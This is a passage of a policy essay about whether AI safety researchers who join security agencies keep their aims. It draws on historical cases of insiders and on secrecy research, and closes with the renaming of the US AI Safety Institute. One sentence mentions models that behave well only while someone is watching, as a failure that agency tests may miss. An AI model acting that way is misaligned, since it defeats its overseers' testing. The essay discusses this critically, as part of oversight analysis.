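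The replacement argument has practical weaknesses too. Suppose the zealous man would advance the research by 10 units a year and George by only 6. Over five years George prevents 20 units. But if he warms to the work and does one unit more each year, he prevents only 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10, and in the sixth year he does more than the zealous man would have done. If the zealous man also joins another weapons laboratory in place of someone who would have managed 8 units a year, he adds 10 units there over five years, which cancels the 10 that George's sacrifice prevented.

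Ruth's position is better than George's in one way. She helps by testing models well, which is what the agency pays her to do, while he helps by doing his job slowly, which he can hardly explain to his employer. Williams's objection therefore applies to her only if the tests serve a program she opposes. But she can't assume that an eager rival would take her post if she didn't. So few people can do the work that the post might stay empty, and then nobody might test the models, or the agency could have to delay using them.

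### Matthew Meselson at the arms control agency

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who misjudged the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, had earlier helped persuade the United States to give up biological weapons. He gave his account at age 94 in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*.

In the summer of 1963 Meselson took a temporary post at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which President Kennedy had set up two years earlier. His laboratory was running well without him, and he liked the idea of a summer in Washington. The agency asked him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe, but he told his boss that he knew nothing about them and would rather study chemical and biological weapons. His boss agreed and gave him the safe and papers of a researcher who had died.

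Meselson had top secret clearance. He read the papers, asked the CIA what other countries were doing, and learned that it had suspicions but little knowledge. Then he visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons center in Maryland. A colonel showed him a building about seven stories high with fake windows. When Meselson asked what it was for, the colonel said the army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

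Meselson thought this was a reason to stop. The United States could afford nuclear weapons, which most countries could not, so showing the world how to kill a city cheaply would give away its advantage. He wrote papers for the agency, whose director asked the White House to look into the subject. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, replied that his staff were too busy and that the agency should study it itself.

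The subject became urgent because West Germany wanted a say over American chemical weapons stored on its soil. The question went to the Committee of Principals, which included the secretaries of state and defense. *Chemical and Biological Weapons*, a memo to that committee from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, is dated 29 October 1963. Meselson recalled that senior people then began to read his papers. Even so, the government kept its biological weapons for another six years.

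By the time the United States gave up biological weapons, Meselson was back at Harvard. He had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). He had also become friends with Henry Kissinger, whose office was next to his laboratory. They met over lunches, and later, when both were going through divorces, they complained together about how cold Harvard was. Soon after Richard Nixon chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, the two men ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

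In May 1969 the White House ordered a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a 13-page paper on the 1925 treaty against using such weapons. Meselson circulated it privately in September. On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether but left open the question of toxins, which are poisons that living things make and chemists can sometimes copy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep all toxins, the State Department wanted to ban them all, and Kissinger proposed to ban only those that came from living organisms.

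Meselson wrote another paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, which was mostly technical but included a section on the president's authority and credibility. There he borrowed a line from a newspaper editorial about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. One evening in Florida, as Nixon prepared to decide, Kissinger called around to find a copy of the paper. Nixon chose the complete ban. Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on credibility was the only part that had mattered to the president.

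### How much Meselson owed to being an outsider

While working in government, Meselson learned that the army was making anthrax and why. That gave him his argument, but he won it as a professor. The Meselson CBW Archive's *1969*, a list of his letters, includes one from January of that year in which he declined a position in the new administration. As a professor, he could organize a petition against government policy, which an employee of the arms control agency could hardly have done. He could also build relationships with young assistants in Congress and brief the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in secret session, and nobody could punish him by ending his career.

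Meselson's friendship with Kissinger probably mattered as much as his independence. Thousands of scientists had signed the petition, but only Meselson could hand Kissinger, the national security adviser, a paper. He advises people who work on other weapons today to "go to the top". But he told Statecraft that he wasn't sure he could have done so without knowing Kissinger, and that even very distinguished people rarely can.

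Meselson was also asking for something the military could give up easily. He recalled that Fort Detrick had great trouble persuading any of the armed services to buy a biological weapon, because commanders could seldom predict how many people it would infect. The Nixon Foundation says the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary. Nixon was also under public pressure after thousands of sheep died near an army test site for nerve gas in 1968. He might have given up biological weapons without Meselson. It is more likely that Meselson brought about the decision on toxins, where Nixon went further than Kissinger had proposed.

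Much of this rests on one man's memory of events more than fifty years earlier, and he makes at least one error, attributing a missile defense plan from the late 1960s to Ronald Reagan. The archive's dated papers support the outline of his story, but not his account of what Kissinger told him about Nixon's reasons. The arms control agency existed to restrain weapons, so nobody there had reason to mind Meselson's views, whereas Ruth is joining an agency with a different main purpose.

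### Offices of Goodness

Congress sometimes tries to build a restraining influence into an agency so that restraint doesn't depend on one persuasive person. *Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger, 2014) examines cases in which Congress wants an agency to respect a value that could interfere with its main job. Police, for example, should prevent crime without violating civil rights. The sociologist Philip Selznick called such values precarious. Congress can try to make many of the agency's staff care about the value, give another organization more say over the agency, or create a small office inside the agency to look after the value. The law professor Margo Schlanger called this kind of office an Office of Goodness. She had run one herself, the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security.

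These offices advise and do not run operations, so they depend on other people being willing to listen. Suppose Ruth heads a new AI safety office at her agency. A colleague who is planning to let an AI agent search foreign networks has no duty to follow her advice. If he trusts her, he will show her the plan in its first week, when she can still persuade him to limit what the agent may do without a human's approval. If he expects her to lecture him or leak the plan, he will show it to her the day before the search starts, or not at all.

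Ruth therefore has to be pleasant, quick and useful, which is how closeness leads to capture. She learns how hard her colleague's job is and which objections he finds reasonable, and she stops making the others. When she approves a plan after winning two small changes, he can tell his superiors and Congress that the safety office has cleared it, which makes the plan harder to criticize than if her office had never existed. She may keep objecting occasionally and still fall into the effectiveness trap over the plans that matter most.

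Schlanger's old office shows how this can look from outside. Border officers may search travelers' laptops and phones without any particular suspicion. In 2009 the department promised that the office would assess how these searches affected civil liberties. According to a summary the department published in 2013, the office concluded that requiring reasonable suspicion would harm operations without any matching benefit to civil liberties. It may have been right, but a civil liberties group would have been very unlikely to reach that conclusion. In a working paper version of her article, Schlanger (2013) warned that nobody should take the effectiveness of these offices for granted. She argued that unless they are meant to be purely cosmetic, somebody has to create and maintain both their influence and their commitment.

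### A civil liberties lawyer among the spies

After the attacks of September 2001, Timothy Edgar lobbied Congress for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposed much of the new surveillance. In 2006 he became deputy to the civil liberties officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Congress had created the officer's post two years earlier. In 2009 he moved to the White House to advise on privacy and cybersecurity. He told the story in his book *Beyond Snowden* (2017).

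Edgar seems to have kept his aim but changed his view of how to achieve it. He came to believe that the people who ran surveillance programs generally took the rules seriously, and that a democracy could run such programs acceptably if it added stronger protections. Many of his former ACLU colleagues would have called this capture. But he still described mass surveillance as a profound threat to everyone's privacy, and he thought that rules dating mostly from the 1970s were inadequate. In 2016 he signed a letter asking President Obama to pardon Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who had leaked thousands of secret files, though he knew the idea would be unpopular with people he had worked with.

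It is harder to show that Edgar changed the agencies. The NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls when he arrived and was still doing so after he left. He may have prevented worse programs that the public has never heard of, and some later reforms may have been easier to carry out because people like him had already thought about them. But the largest change came in 2015, when Congress ended the telephone records program, two years after Snowden revealed it by breaking secrecy rules that Edgar had kept. Edgar himself gave the leaks much of the credit for the reforms that followed.

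The same leaks led the NSA to appoint its first chief risk officer, Anne Neuberger, to rethink how it weighed missions, risks and openness. She later held a senior post in the Biden White House. In *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), an essay for the think tank CNAS, she wrote that it is never enough to ask whether a program is lawful, and that officials should also ask whether it is wise. Yet she thought the AI company Anthropic had overreached when it asked for restrictions beyond those in the law in its dispute with the Pentagon over broad surveillance and autonomous weapons.

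Neuberger defended this view by arguing that Congress and the courts, unlike a company, answer to the public for such choices. A skeptic might call it an agency view in reformer's language. But she also wrote that it was unclear why the Pentagon wanted the freedom to use AI on commercial data about Americans. And she praised the "listening tour" in which defense officials consulted outsiders after Google withdrew from Maven, a military AI project. In her account, the tour led to the Pentagon's first principles for responsible AI. The pressure in that case came from outside, but it took insiders to turn it into policy.

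### Psychologists as safety monitors

The American Psychological Association (APA) made a bolder claim for insiders. During the "war on terror", psychologists advised interrogators at Guantanamo Bay, where the United States held foreign prisoners. In 2005 an APA task force decided that this was ethical, partly on the grounds that psychologists could keep interrogations safe. Ten years later the APA published *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), an investigation it had commissioned from a law firm.

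The safety argument came from a respectable practice in military training. The American military trains some soldiers to withstand capture by putting them through mock interrogations. People with complete control over others tend to treat them more and more harshly, even when everyone is acting, so a psychologist watches the instructors and stops anyone who goes too far. Defenders of the APA's policy thought a psychologist could do the same at Guantanamo.

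Hoffman and colleagues called this either naive or disingenuous, because the psychologist would also be helping to make the interrogation effective. Suppose a detainee refuses to talk and the interrogator wants to keep him awake for another night. The psychologist should object as safety monitor, but as adviser he also wants the man to talk, and he will have to work with the same interrogator next week. In training, nobody is hoping to prevent a real attack, so the psychologist loses nothing by stopping the exercise. The investigators acknowledged that a mature and confident psychologist might resist the pressure, but he would have only his own judgment to rely on, because the task force had set no clear limit that he could cite.

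They found that this vagueness was deliberate. APA officials had worked privately with Defense Department psychologists to produce guidelines that put no significant new limits on interrogators. The officials wanted the favor of the department, which was among the largest employers of psychologists, as well as good publicity and a larger role for the profession. One draft would have barred psychologists from advising on techniques that cause psychological distress, with a large exception for preventing violence. An army psychologist on the task force objected and handwrote a replacement that only asked psychologists to be mindful that a detainee might be innocent or know nothing useful.

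Three members from outside the department, Michael Wessells, Jean Maria Arrigo and Nina Thomas, wanted the guidelines to use definitions from international law. Wessells also wanted them to name techniques such as sleep deprivation and stress positions. One of the department's members answered that he could not publicly oppose the government. APA leaders promised Wessells a casebook of specific examples within four to six months, and all three outsiders accepted the report. They told the investigators that they had also felt strong pressure from the larger group, and mentioned groupthink. Six months later, Wessells learned that nobody had started on the casebook, and he resigned. APA leaders kept citing the three outsiders' agreement as proof that the report was balanced.

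Several people the investigators criticized disputed the findings and sued for defamation, but the APA's leaders accepted the findings. VOA quoted Nadine Kaslow, a former APA president, describing a "lack of independence from government influence". Later in 2015 the APA's council voted almost unanimously to keep psychologists out of national security interrogations.

The investigators studied how the APA wrote its policy rather than how each psychologist behaved at Guantanamo. At least one psychologist on the inside did help restrain interrogators. Michael Gelles, who worked for the Navy's criminal investigators, learned in 2002 of interrogation methods at Guantanamo that alarmed him. His director took the matter to Alberto Mora, the Navy's chief lawyer, who was senior enough to challenge the Pentagon's leaders and threatened to put his objections in a signed memo. In January 2003 the defense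 secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, withdrew his approval of the harshest techniques, though he approved a revised list that April. Gelles later sat on the APA's task force, and he told Hoffman and colleagues that he doubted psychologists were especially suited to being safety monitors.

### What resistance cost Oppenheimer

Robert Oppenheimer had more standing than any of these people when he advised against the hydrogen bomb. After running Los Alamos, he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some officials and physicists wanted to respond by building a weapon perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The commission secretly asked the committee for its opinion before the public knew about the decision.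 People hope to get this sort of early warning by working inside.

In October all eight members at the meeting advised against a crash program. They doubted that the design would work and preferred to build more and better atomic bombs. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the new bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that nobody should ever produce it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil in any light and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge against it. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to continue. Oppenheimer stayed on as chairman until 1952. When other physicists found a better design in 1951, he called it "technically sweet" and stopped resisting.

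His opponents later used this advice against him. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secrets while they investigated. The commission's charges mostly concerned communist friends and relatives from before the war, but also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing that lasted more than three weeks, a panel found him loyal and discreet but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On 29 June 1954 the commission also voted against restoring the clearance, by four to one, a day before it would have expired anyway. The government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

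Dissent was only one reason for Oppenheimer's fall. He admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and he had humiliated Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953. Fermi and Rabi had given much the same advice in stronger words, and both kept their clearances. Oppenheimer's enemies could remove him because his file gave them other grounds. A safety researcher with Chinese co-authors might be in a similar position. She could give unwelcome advice for years without trouble, then find after a change of leadership that investigators have started looking into people she met at a conference.

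### Comparing the cases

| | Formal authority | Outside base | Allies at the top | Fit with the agency's interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meselson | None in 1969 | Harvard professorship | Kissinger | Strong | Nixon renounced biological weapons and toxins |
| Edgar | Advisory | None while he served | Some, at the White House | Partial | Hard to see before the leaks |
| Psychologists at Guantanamo | Advisory | An association eager to please the Pentagon | None for stricter limits | Weak | The guidelines set no real limit |
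| Oppenheimer | Advisory, as chairman | Directorship of a research institute | Few, and fewer after 1952 | Weak after the Soviet test | Truman went ahead, and Oppenheimer lost his clearance |

Formal authority explains little in these cases, because none of these people could forbid anything. Oppenheimer lost despite having the highest position of them, while Meselson had no position in 1969. These cases can't show what an insider with a veto would achieve.

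An outside base protects a person more reliably than it protects the policy they want. Oppenheimer kept his post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton after the government dropped him, but that did nothing to stop the bomb. The psychologists also seemed to have a base in their profession, which had its own code of ethics, but it didn't help them because the profession wanted the Pentagon's jobs and money. Ruth should ask who funds the university or nonprofit she might go back to.

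Insiders succeed most often when they have an ally at the top and their aims fit the agency's interest. Gelles's brief success is an example, since Mora could reach the people around Rumsfeld. But if a recruit's plan relies on one sympathetic director, it lasts only until that director leaves. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman in 1949, agreed with Oppenheimer but had already decided to resign, and four years later Strauss had the job.

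The importance of fit suggests that people who hope to change an agency from within succeed mainly when the agency loses little by agreeing. Ruth would have a fair chance of persuading her agency to guard its models against theft, or to keep an AI agent from exceeding its orders, since commanders want weapons that obey them. She would have far less chance of persuading it to support a pause in training while a rival kept going. If she cares most about a pause, these cases give her little reason to pursue it from inside.

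But an insider is well placed to notice when an agency misjudges its own interest. The colonel at Fort Detrick thought the best thing about anthrax was that it was cheap. Meselson argued, in terms any general could accept, that its low cost was the reason to get rid of it.

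## Whether secrecy cuts recruits off from correction

Ruth's friends would mind the job less if they could still talk her out of a mistake. People who expect the agency to change her doubt her friends could, because she can no longer tell outsiders her reasons and hear what is wrong with her reasoning. People who think she has learned something say her cleared colleagues can correct her. Those who expect her to keep her purpose rely on old friends to hold her to it. Secrecy matters less if, as the selection view assumes, Ruth had formed most of her opinions before she signed anything.

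### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

In late 1968 Henry Kissinger, who was about to join Nixon's White House, asked Daniel Ellsberg for advice on Vietnam. Ellsberg had analyzed the war for the Pentagon and for RAND, a research institute that works largely for the government, and had held several clearances above top secret. At their meeting, he warned Kissinger what such clearances would do to him. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir, *Secrets*.

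Ellsberg said Kissinger would at first feel exhilarated by so much new information. Almost at once he would also feel like a fool, because he had spent years writing about presidents' decisions without knowing that this material existed, while officials he met all the time kept it from him. After about two weeks he would forget that he had ever managed without the files and start to see everyone who lacked them as a fool. He would notice only after two or three years that the secret material left a great deal out, was often wrong and could mislead him as badly as a newspaper.

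By then Kissinger would have lost the habit of listening. Whenever someone without the clearances advised him, he would wonder whether that person would give the same advice if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg thought this mental exercise was so torturous that people give it up and stop listening. Because they also have to hide what they know, they start to use conversations to manage what the other person believes. Kissinger would become "something like a moron", unable to learn from most people in the world, however experienced they were. Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

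Insiders can have good reason to discount advice from people who haven't seen what they have. In September 1961, an outsider might have called for more American missiles because of the missile gap, but satellite photographs had already undermined that argument, and an official who had seen them was right to ignore it. An insider who discounts all outside advice, though, also loses criticism that the secret information doesn't affect. Suppose Naomi, Ruth's twin, makes ten criticisms of the way governments test AI models, and Ruth's files bear on two of them. Ruth could set those two aside and use the other eight. However, she has to work out which two they are without giving anything away by her questions, and if she is tired she may discount all ten.

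*Secrets* appeared in 2002, so its account of the conversation is one man's recollection 34 years later. Ellsberg had spent most of that time as a famous critic of official secrecy, and he is unlikely to have remembered such a long speech word for word. Kissinger's own conduct only partly supports Ellsberg's account. Within a year of the warning, Kissinger was taking advice on biological weapons from Matthew Meselson, but Meselson was a friend who had once held a top secret clearance, and a stranger with the same arguments might have had less success.

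Even if the effect wears off on Ellsberg's timetable, it may do so too late for Ruth. Outsiders may find a flaw in a model during her first year at the agency. If she doesn't take them seriously again until her third, the agency may already have replaced the model.

### The secrecy heuristic

A person may also overrate a document because it is secret. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) ran three experiments on American foreign policy to test whether people use secrecy as a rule of thumb for judging quality. In one, participants making recommendations about political candidates abroad gave secret information more weight than public information.

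In another experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two policy papers from the 1990s on whether the United States should try to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute, the State Department's paper favored intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it. Every student read both papers, but the researchers told some that the State Department's had been secret and others that the council's had. Students who thought the council's paper had been secret rated its quality at 8 out of 11 on average. Those who thought it had always been public rated the same text 1.11 points lower, at 6.89.

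The remaining experiment in *The Secrecy Heuristic* again found that people rated a council document more highly when they believed it was secret. They also judged other people's decisions more favorably when those decisions were based on secret information. A secret source may therefore protect a decision from criticism as well as make a document more persuasive. After Edward Snowden's leaks, two of the researchers argued in The New York Times that the public was weighing privacy against the value of secret information, and that people tend to overestimate that value.

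The rule of thumb makes some sense. The blog Sources and Methods (2013), summarizing the research, noted that secret information is sometimes better, particularly about rivals, who have reason to lie in public. But a student in Colorado reading an old paper about Peru has little at stake and no experience with such documents, so the result may not apply to professionals.

Later studies have had mixed results, according to a literature review in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026). Pedersen and Jansen found that professionals as well as students gave secret information more weight, but the effect disappeared on simpler problems. Mandel and colleagues found no effect when they gave people information about a report without the report itself. Such information can include the grades that NATO intelligence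 staff give a report, a letter for how reliable its source has been and a number for how likely the information is to be true. Perhaps readers rely on the secret classification when the material is difficult and nobody has given them a direct measure of its quality, as is the case with much of what Ruth reads.

An effect of this size would matter mainly when two reports deserve similar ratings. Suppose public test results on a foreign model deserve 7.5 out of 11, and an intercepted message in which a manager praises the model deserves 7. If the secret label adds 1.1 points to the message's rating, Ruth will trust the manager's praise more than the test results.

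American officials are supposed to mark a document secret if its release could seriously damage national security, whether or not it is accurate. Even a false report can qualify if releasing it would expose the person who supplied it. About 4.2 million Americans held clearances in 2019, according to Hathaway (2021), and they produced tens of millions of newly classified documents. Yet a paper from the National Intelligence University (2021), which educates American intelligence officers, acknowledges that the agencies strongly prefer classified sources to open ones, and that this sometimes reduces accuracy.

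### Loyalty and isolation

Keeping secrets may also change what Ruth is willing to say. Hugh Gusterson thought that secrecy, like nuclear tests, helped turn newcomers at Livermore into full members. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament, reproduces a passage on this from his *Nuclear Rites*. In it, he writes that the clearance investigation and the daily routine of guarding documents set weapons scientists apart as a privileged but somewhat isolated elite, and taught them loyalty to the group. Scientists also had a vague sense that someone might be watching them, which some came to internalize. Gusterson was describing a tendency, because the laboratory applied its rules unevenly and scientists interpreted them differently.

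The group also quotes from Debra Rosenthal's *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990), for which she interviewed scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory. At Sandia, a scientist could lose his job for three security infractions, and leaving a safe's dial on the last number of its combination counted as one. Some academics refused to send draft articles to people who did classified work. A young weapons designer at Los Alamos complained that nobody reviewed his group's research, so people could do very bad technical work without anyone knowing. He thought his colleagues believed the physics of 1955 was still the state of the art.

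His account may not be typical, since he was disgruntled and hoped to leave, and a disarmament group has no reason to quote contented designers. But the problem he described would be serious for an AI tester. If Ruth's method misses a whole class of failures, her colleagues are likely to miss it too because they use the same method, while a researcher elsewhere might notice it quickly.

Larger studies support what Gusterson wrote about privilege and isolation. *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) combined surveys and experiments with 12,211 people in many kinds of job. It compared people who were keeping a secret for their employer with people who had kept one in the past or whose jobs required none. Keeping a secret made people feel more isolated but also gave them a sense of status, and they found their work both more stressful and more meaningful. The researchers measured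 feelings and did not test whether anyone's opinions changed. Still, the results suggest why a recruit might put up with isolation, since the rule that keeps her from talking to friends also makes her feel important. *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don't tell anyone!* adds that secrets bring status only if other people know that someone has them, so Ruth gains a little whenever she tells a dinner guest that she can't discuss her work.

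Ellsberg, in *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, tried to explain why officials keep these promises even when they learn of serious wrongdoing. Ruth promises secrecy before she knows what the secrets are. Ellsberg thought such a promise binds people more tightly than one made with full knowledge, because the agency offers it as an honor. Her colleagues' trust becomes part of her self-respect, and if she broke her promise she would feel shame as well as fear for her career. He compared losing that trust to having a ruined credit rating, and losing all clearances to social death.

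The promise also requires lying. Tony Russo, a close friend at RAND, asked Ellsberg several times whether he knew anyone who had worked on a secret study of the war. Ellsberg had worked on it and kept a copy in his office safe, but he told Russo no, and later recalled that the lie came easily. A friend in Russo's position can't correct an insider, however carefully the insider listens, because the friend is responding to a false account.

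In 1971 Ellsberg gave that study, later known as the Pentagon Papers, to the press. For at least fifteen years after his trial ended in 1973, all but two or three of his former colleagues refused to be in a room with him, because any sign of sympathy might have endangered their clearances. Ruth would risk much less by arguing in a meeting than Ellsberg did by copying thousands of secret pages. He also hoped to encourage whistleblowers, so he had reason to stress how strongly the habit of secrecy holds people. He broke that habit himself after keeping secrets for about twelve years.

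### Writing after leaving

Resigning would not free Ruth to discuss her work. Suppose she leaves and writes an article arguing that her agency's tests miss models that behave well only while someone is watching. The agreement she signed when she joined requires her to send the draft to the agency's reviewers before an editor sees it. They may consult other agencies and then mark the passages they consider classified. Ruth can rewrite those passages, argue that the facts are already public, or appeal. She can also go to court, where judges usually defer to the government about what is classified.

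Reviewers may leave her criticism intact but cut the only convincing example. They can also take months, and if Congress votes in three weeks, a delay does as much harm as a refusal. Timothy Edgar, the civil liberties lawyer who had worked in intelligence, and four other former officials sued over the review system, but a federal appeals court rejected their challenge in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021).

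Curlee (2026) argued in *The Censorship Machine* that most censorship of former officials happens when they decide not to write at all, because they fear never working again. She is a former CIA analyst whom the White House dismissed from the National Security Council staff in April 2025, and the CIA's reviewers had cleared every word of her article.

Her main evidence concerns clearances. On its first day in January 2025, the Trump administration withdrew the clearances of 50 named people. In March it named 15 more, including a lawyer who had represented whistleblowers. A judge ordered the government to restore his clearance. It did so in January 2026 but appealed, arguing that courts cannot review such decisions whatever the motive. Most national security jobs at private contractors also require a clearance, so an official who loses it may be unable to find other work in the field. Curlee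 applied for jobs for nine months without getting an interview. In May 2026 the administration proposed a nondisclosure agreement for the whole federal workforce. It would cover internal deliberations as well as classified facts, and would still bind people after they left.

Curlee contrasts the thousands of officials who lost their jobs with the handful who have criticized the administration under their own names. That comparison can't show why the others are silent. Many lost their jobs in broad cuts and may have had no secret abuse to report, and few national security officials spoke out in earlier decades either. Her account of the incentives is more convincing. Ruth, however, has job options that most intelligence officers lack, because AI companies and universities hire people without clearances. She keeps those options only while those employers still value her, and she can't show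 them any of her secret results.

### What secrecy protects

Some of the information Ruth can't share could expose a source, and an open discussion of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could help someone else do the same. Secrecy can even make correction easier inside government. War on the Rocks published an argument that advisers speak more frankly to powerful people in private. In a closed meeting, Ruth can tell an official that his favorite AI system is unsafe without humiliating him. At a public hearing, she might soften the warning, or he might feel obliged to defend the system.

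AI safety researchers withhold information too. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how true information can do harm when it spreads. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse.

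Ruth already knew that some findings should stay secret when she joined the agency, but she lost the freedom to choose her critics there. At the nonprofit, she could show a dangerous result to any biologist she trusted. Now the biologist needs a clearance and a work-related reason to see it, and the person best able to find her mistake may have neither.

### Dissent channels and outside reviewers

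Agencies have procedures for correcting errors without publishing secrets, though the evidence that these procedures work comes mostly from individual cases. An American intelligence employee with an urgent concern can go to an inspector general, who investigates the agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

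In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this procedure to report President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence did not send it to Congress within the seven days. Atkinson told Congress that it existed, and the committees received it in late September. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. The complaint reached Congress because Atkinson was willing to contradict his superior, and his dismissal may make later inspectors general less willing to do the same.

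Curlee thinks internal channels have grown much weaker since then. The board that hears federal employees' appeals received more than 20,000 cases in fiscal 2025, four times the usual number. The office that protects whistleblowers dropped the cases of more than 2,000 dismissed employees. These figures mostly reflect mass dismissals, and neither body handles most complaints from intelligence staff, so the figures are weak evidence of what would happen if Ruth complained.

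Diplomats can use the Dissent Channel to send objections past their superiors to senior State Department officials. In July 2021, 23 members of the embassy staff in Kabul used it to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left at the end of August. The city fell on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete. The warning had reached Washington a month in advance, but the evacuation was still chaotic.

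*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes another safeguard, this one for the quality of analysis. American intelligence analysts have to follow written standards, and an ombudsman checks their reports. The standards require them to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. If the secret stamp mainly influences readers who have no better guide to quality, describing the sources should weaken its influence. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, told senators that analysts of Russia and analysts of China had applied different standards to interference in the 2020 election. He was free to criticize work that outsiders could not have read, but his report came two months after the vote.

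An agency can also give outsiders clearances and ask them to check its conclusions. *Too Many Secrets* argues that clearances cut these overseers off from the public scrutiny that is supposed to keep them honest. With the 1959 missile panel, the problem was simply that members relied on the same incomplete evidence as the agencies. An AI agency could partly avoid this by letting cleared reviewers run their own tests on a model before they read the staff's results.

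### Which outlook secrecy changes most

Secrecy explains Ruth's changed attitude to secrecy more plausibly than it explains her other two changes. She practices it every day, her colleagues respect her for it, and a lapse could end her career. At first she may only be complying, but Gusterson and Ellsberg both describe people who internalized such rules, although neither measured how common this was.

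Secrecy probably affects her threat perception less directly. Her agency's secret files are mostly about foreign states, while much of the best evidence on AI accidents is in public papers. If she gives secret reports a little extra weight, she will therefore tend to give more weight to the threat from the rival, and the reports that reach her are already filtered toward the alarming ones. She also hears less from people who might tell her she is overreacting. But the extra weight people gave secret information in experiments was modest and didn't appear in every study, so it is unlikely to reverse her ranking of dangers on its own.

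Secrecy has the weakest link to adversary focus. A person can keep secrets for thirty years without getting into the habit of asking first what Beijing would do. That habit more likely comes from the agency's mission and from elected leaders, since even newcomers such as Clayton and Kupor share it. Secrecy may still help the habit last by keeping people like Naomi, who would ask about accidents first, out of the meetings.

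## What is known about AI safety people in government

Nobody seems to have followed safety-motivated recruits through a government career the way Oberfield followed police officers. The direct evidence is mostly news reports about two small testing bodies, one American and one British, and writing by a few of their staff. Both bodies belong to civilian departments and are more open than Ruth's agency, so someone who changed little there might still change in a job that requires a security clearance. They are useful cases because both hired well-known safety researchers, and their governments removed the word "safety" from both names within four months in 2025.

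### The American institute

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts the institute's funding at $10 million and its staff at around a dozen. The institute tested advanced models and wrote guidelines, but had no power to regulate. In April 2024 the commerce secretary named Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had led research at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

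The first director of the US AI Safety Institute left soon after Trump returned to office. On 3 June 2025 a new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced "under the direction of President Trump" that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted his plan to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center would also study the dangers of using adversaries' AI systems. His examples did not include loss of control, which governments had named alongside misuse at the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety.

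The institute's work changed less than its name. NIST's staff page *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, which predates the change, already described Christiano's job as testing models for "capabilities of national security concern". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

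In April 2026 the center's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days. The White House had realized he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned after three months.

Trump's June executive order gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering such jobs, explains that the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop the classified test used for that decision, and NIST is only consulted. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal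 report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI the same month to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order.

The center had still not resumed publishing in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It was now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent director, and its funding was still $10 million a year. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

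### The British institute

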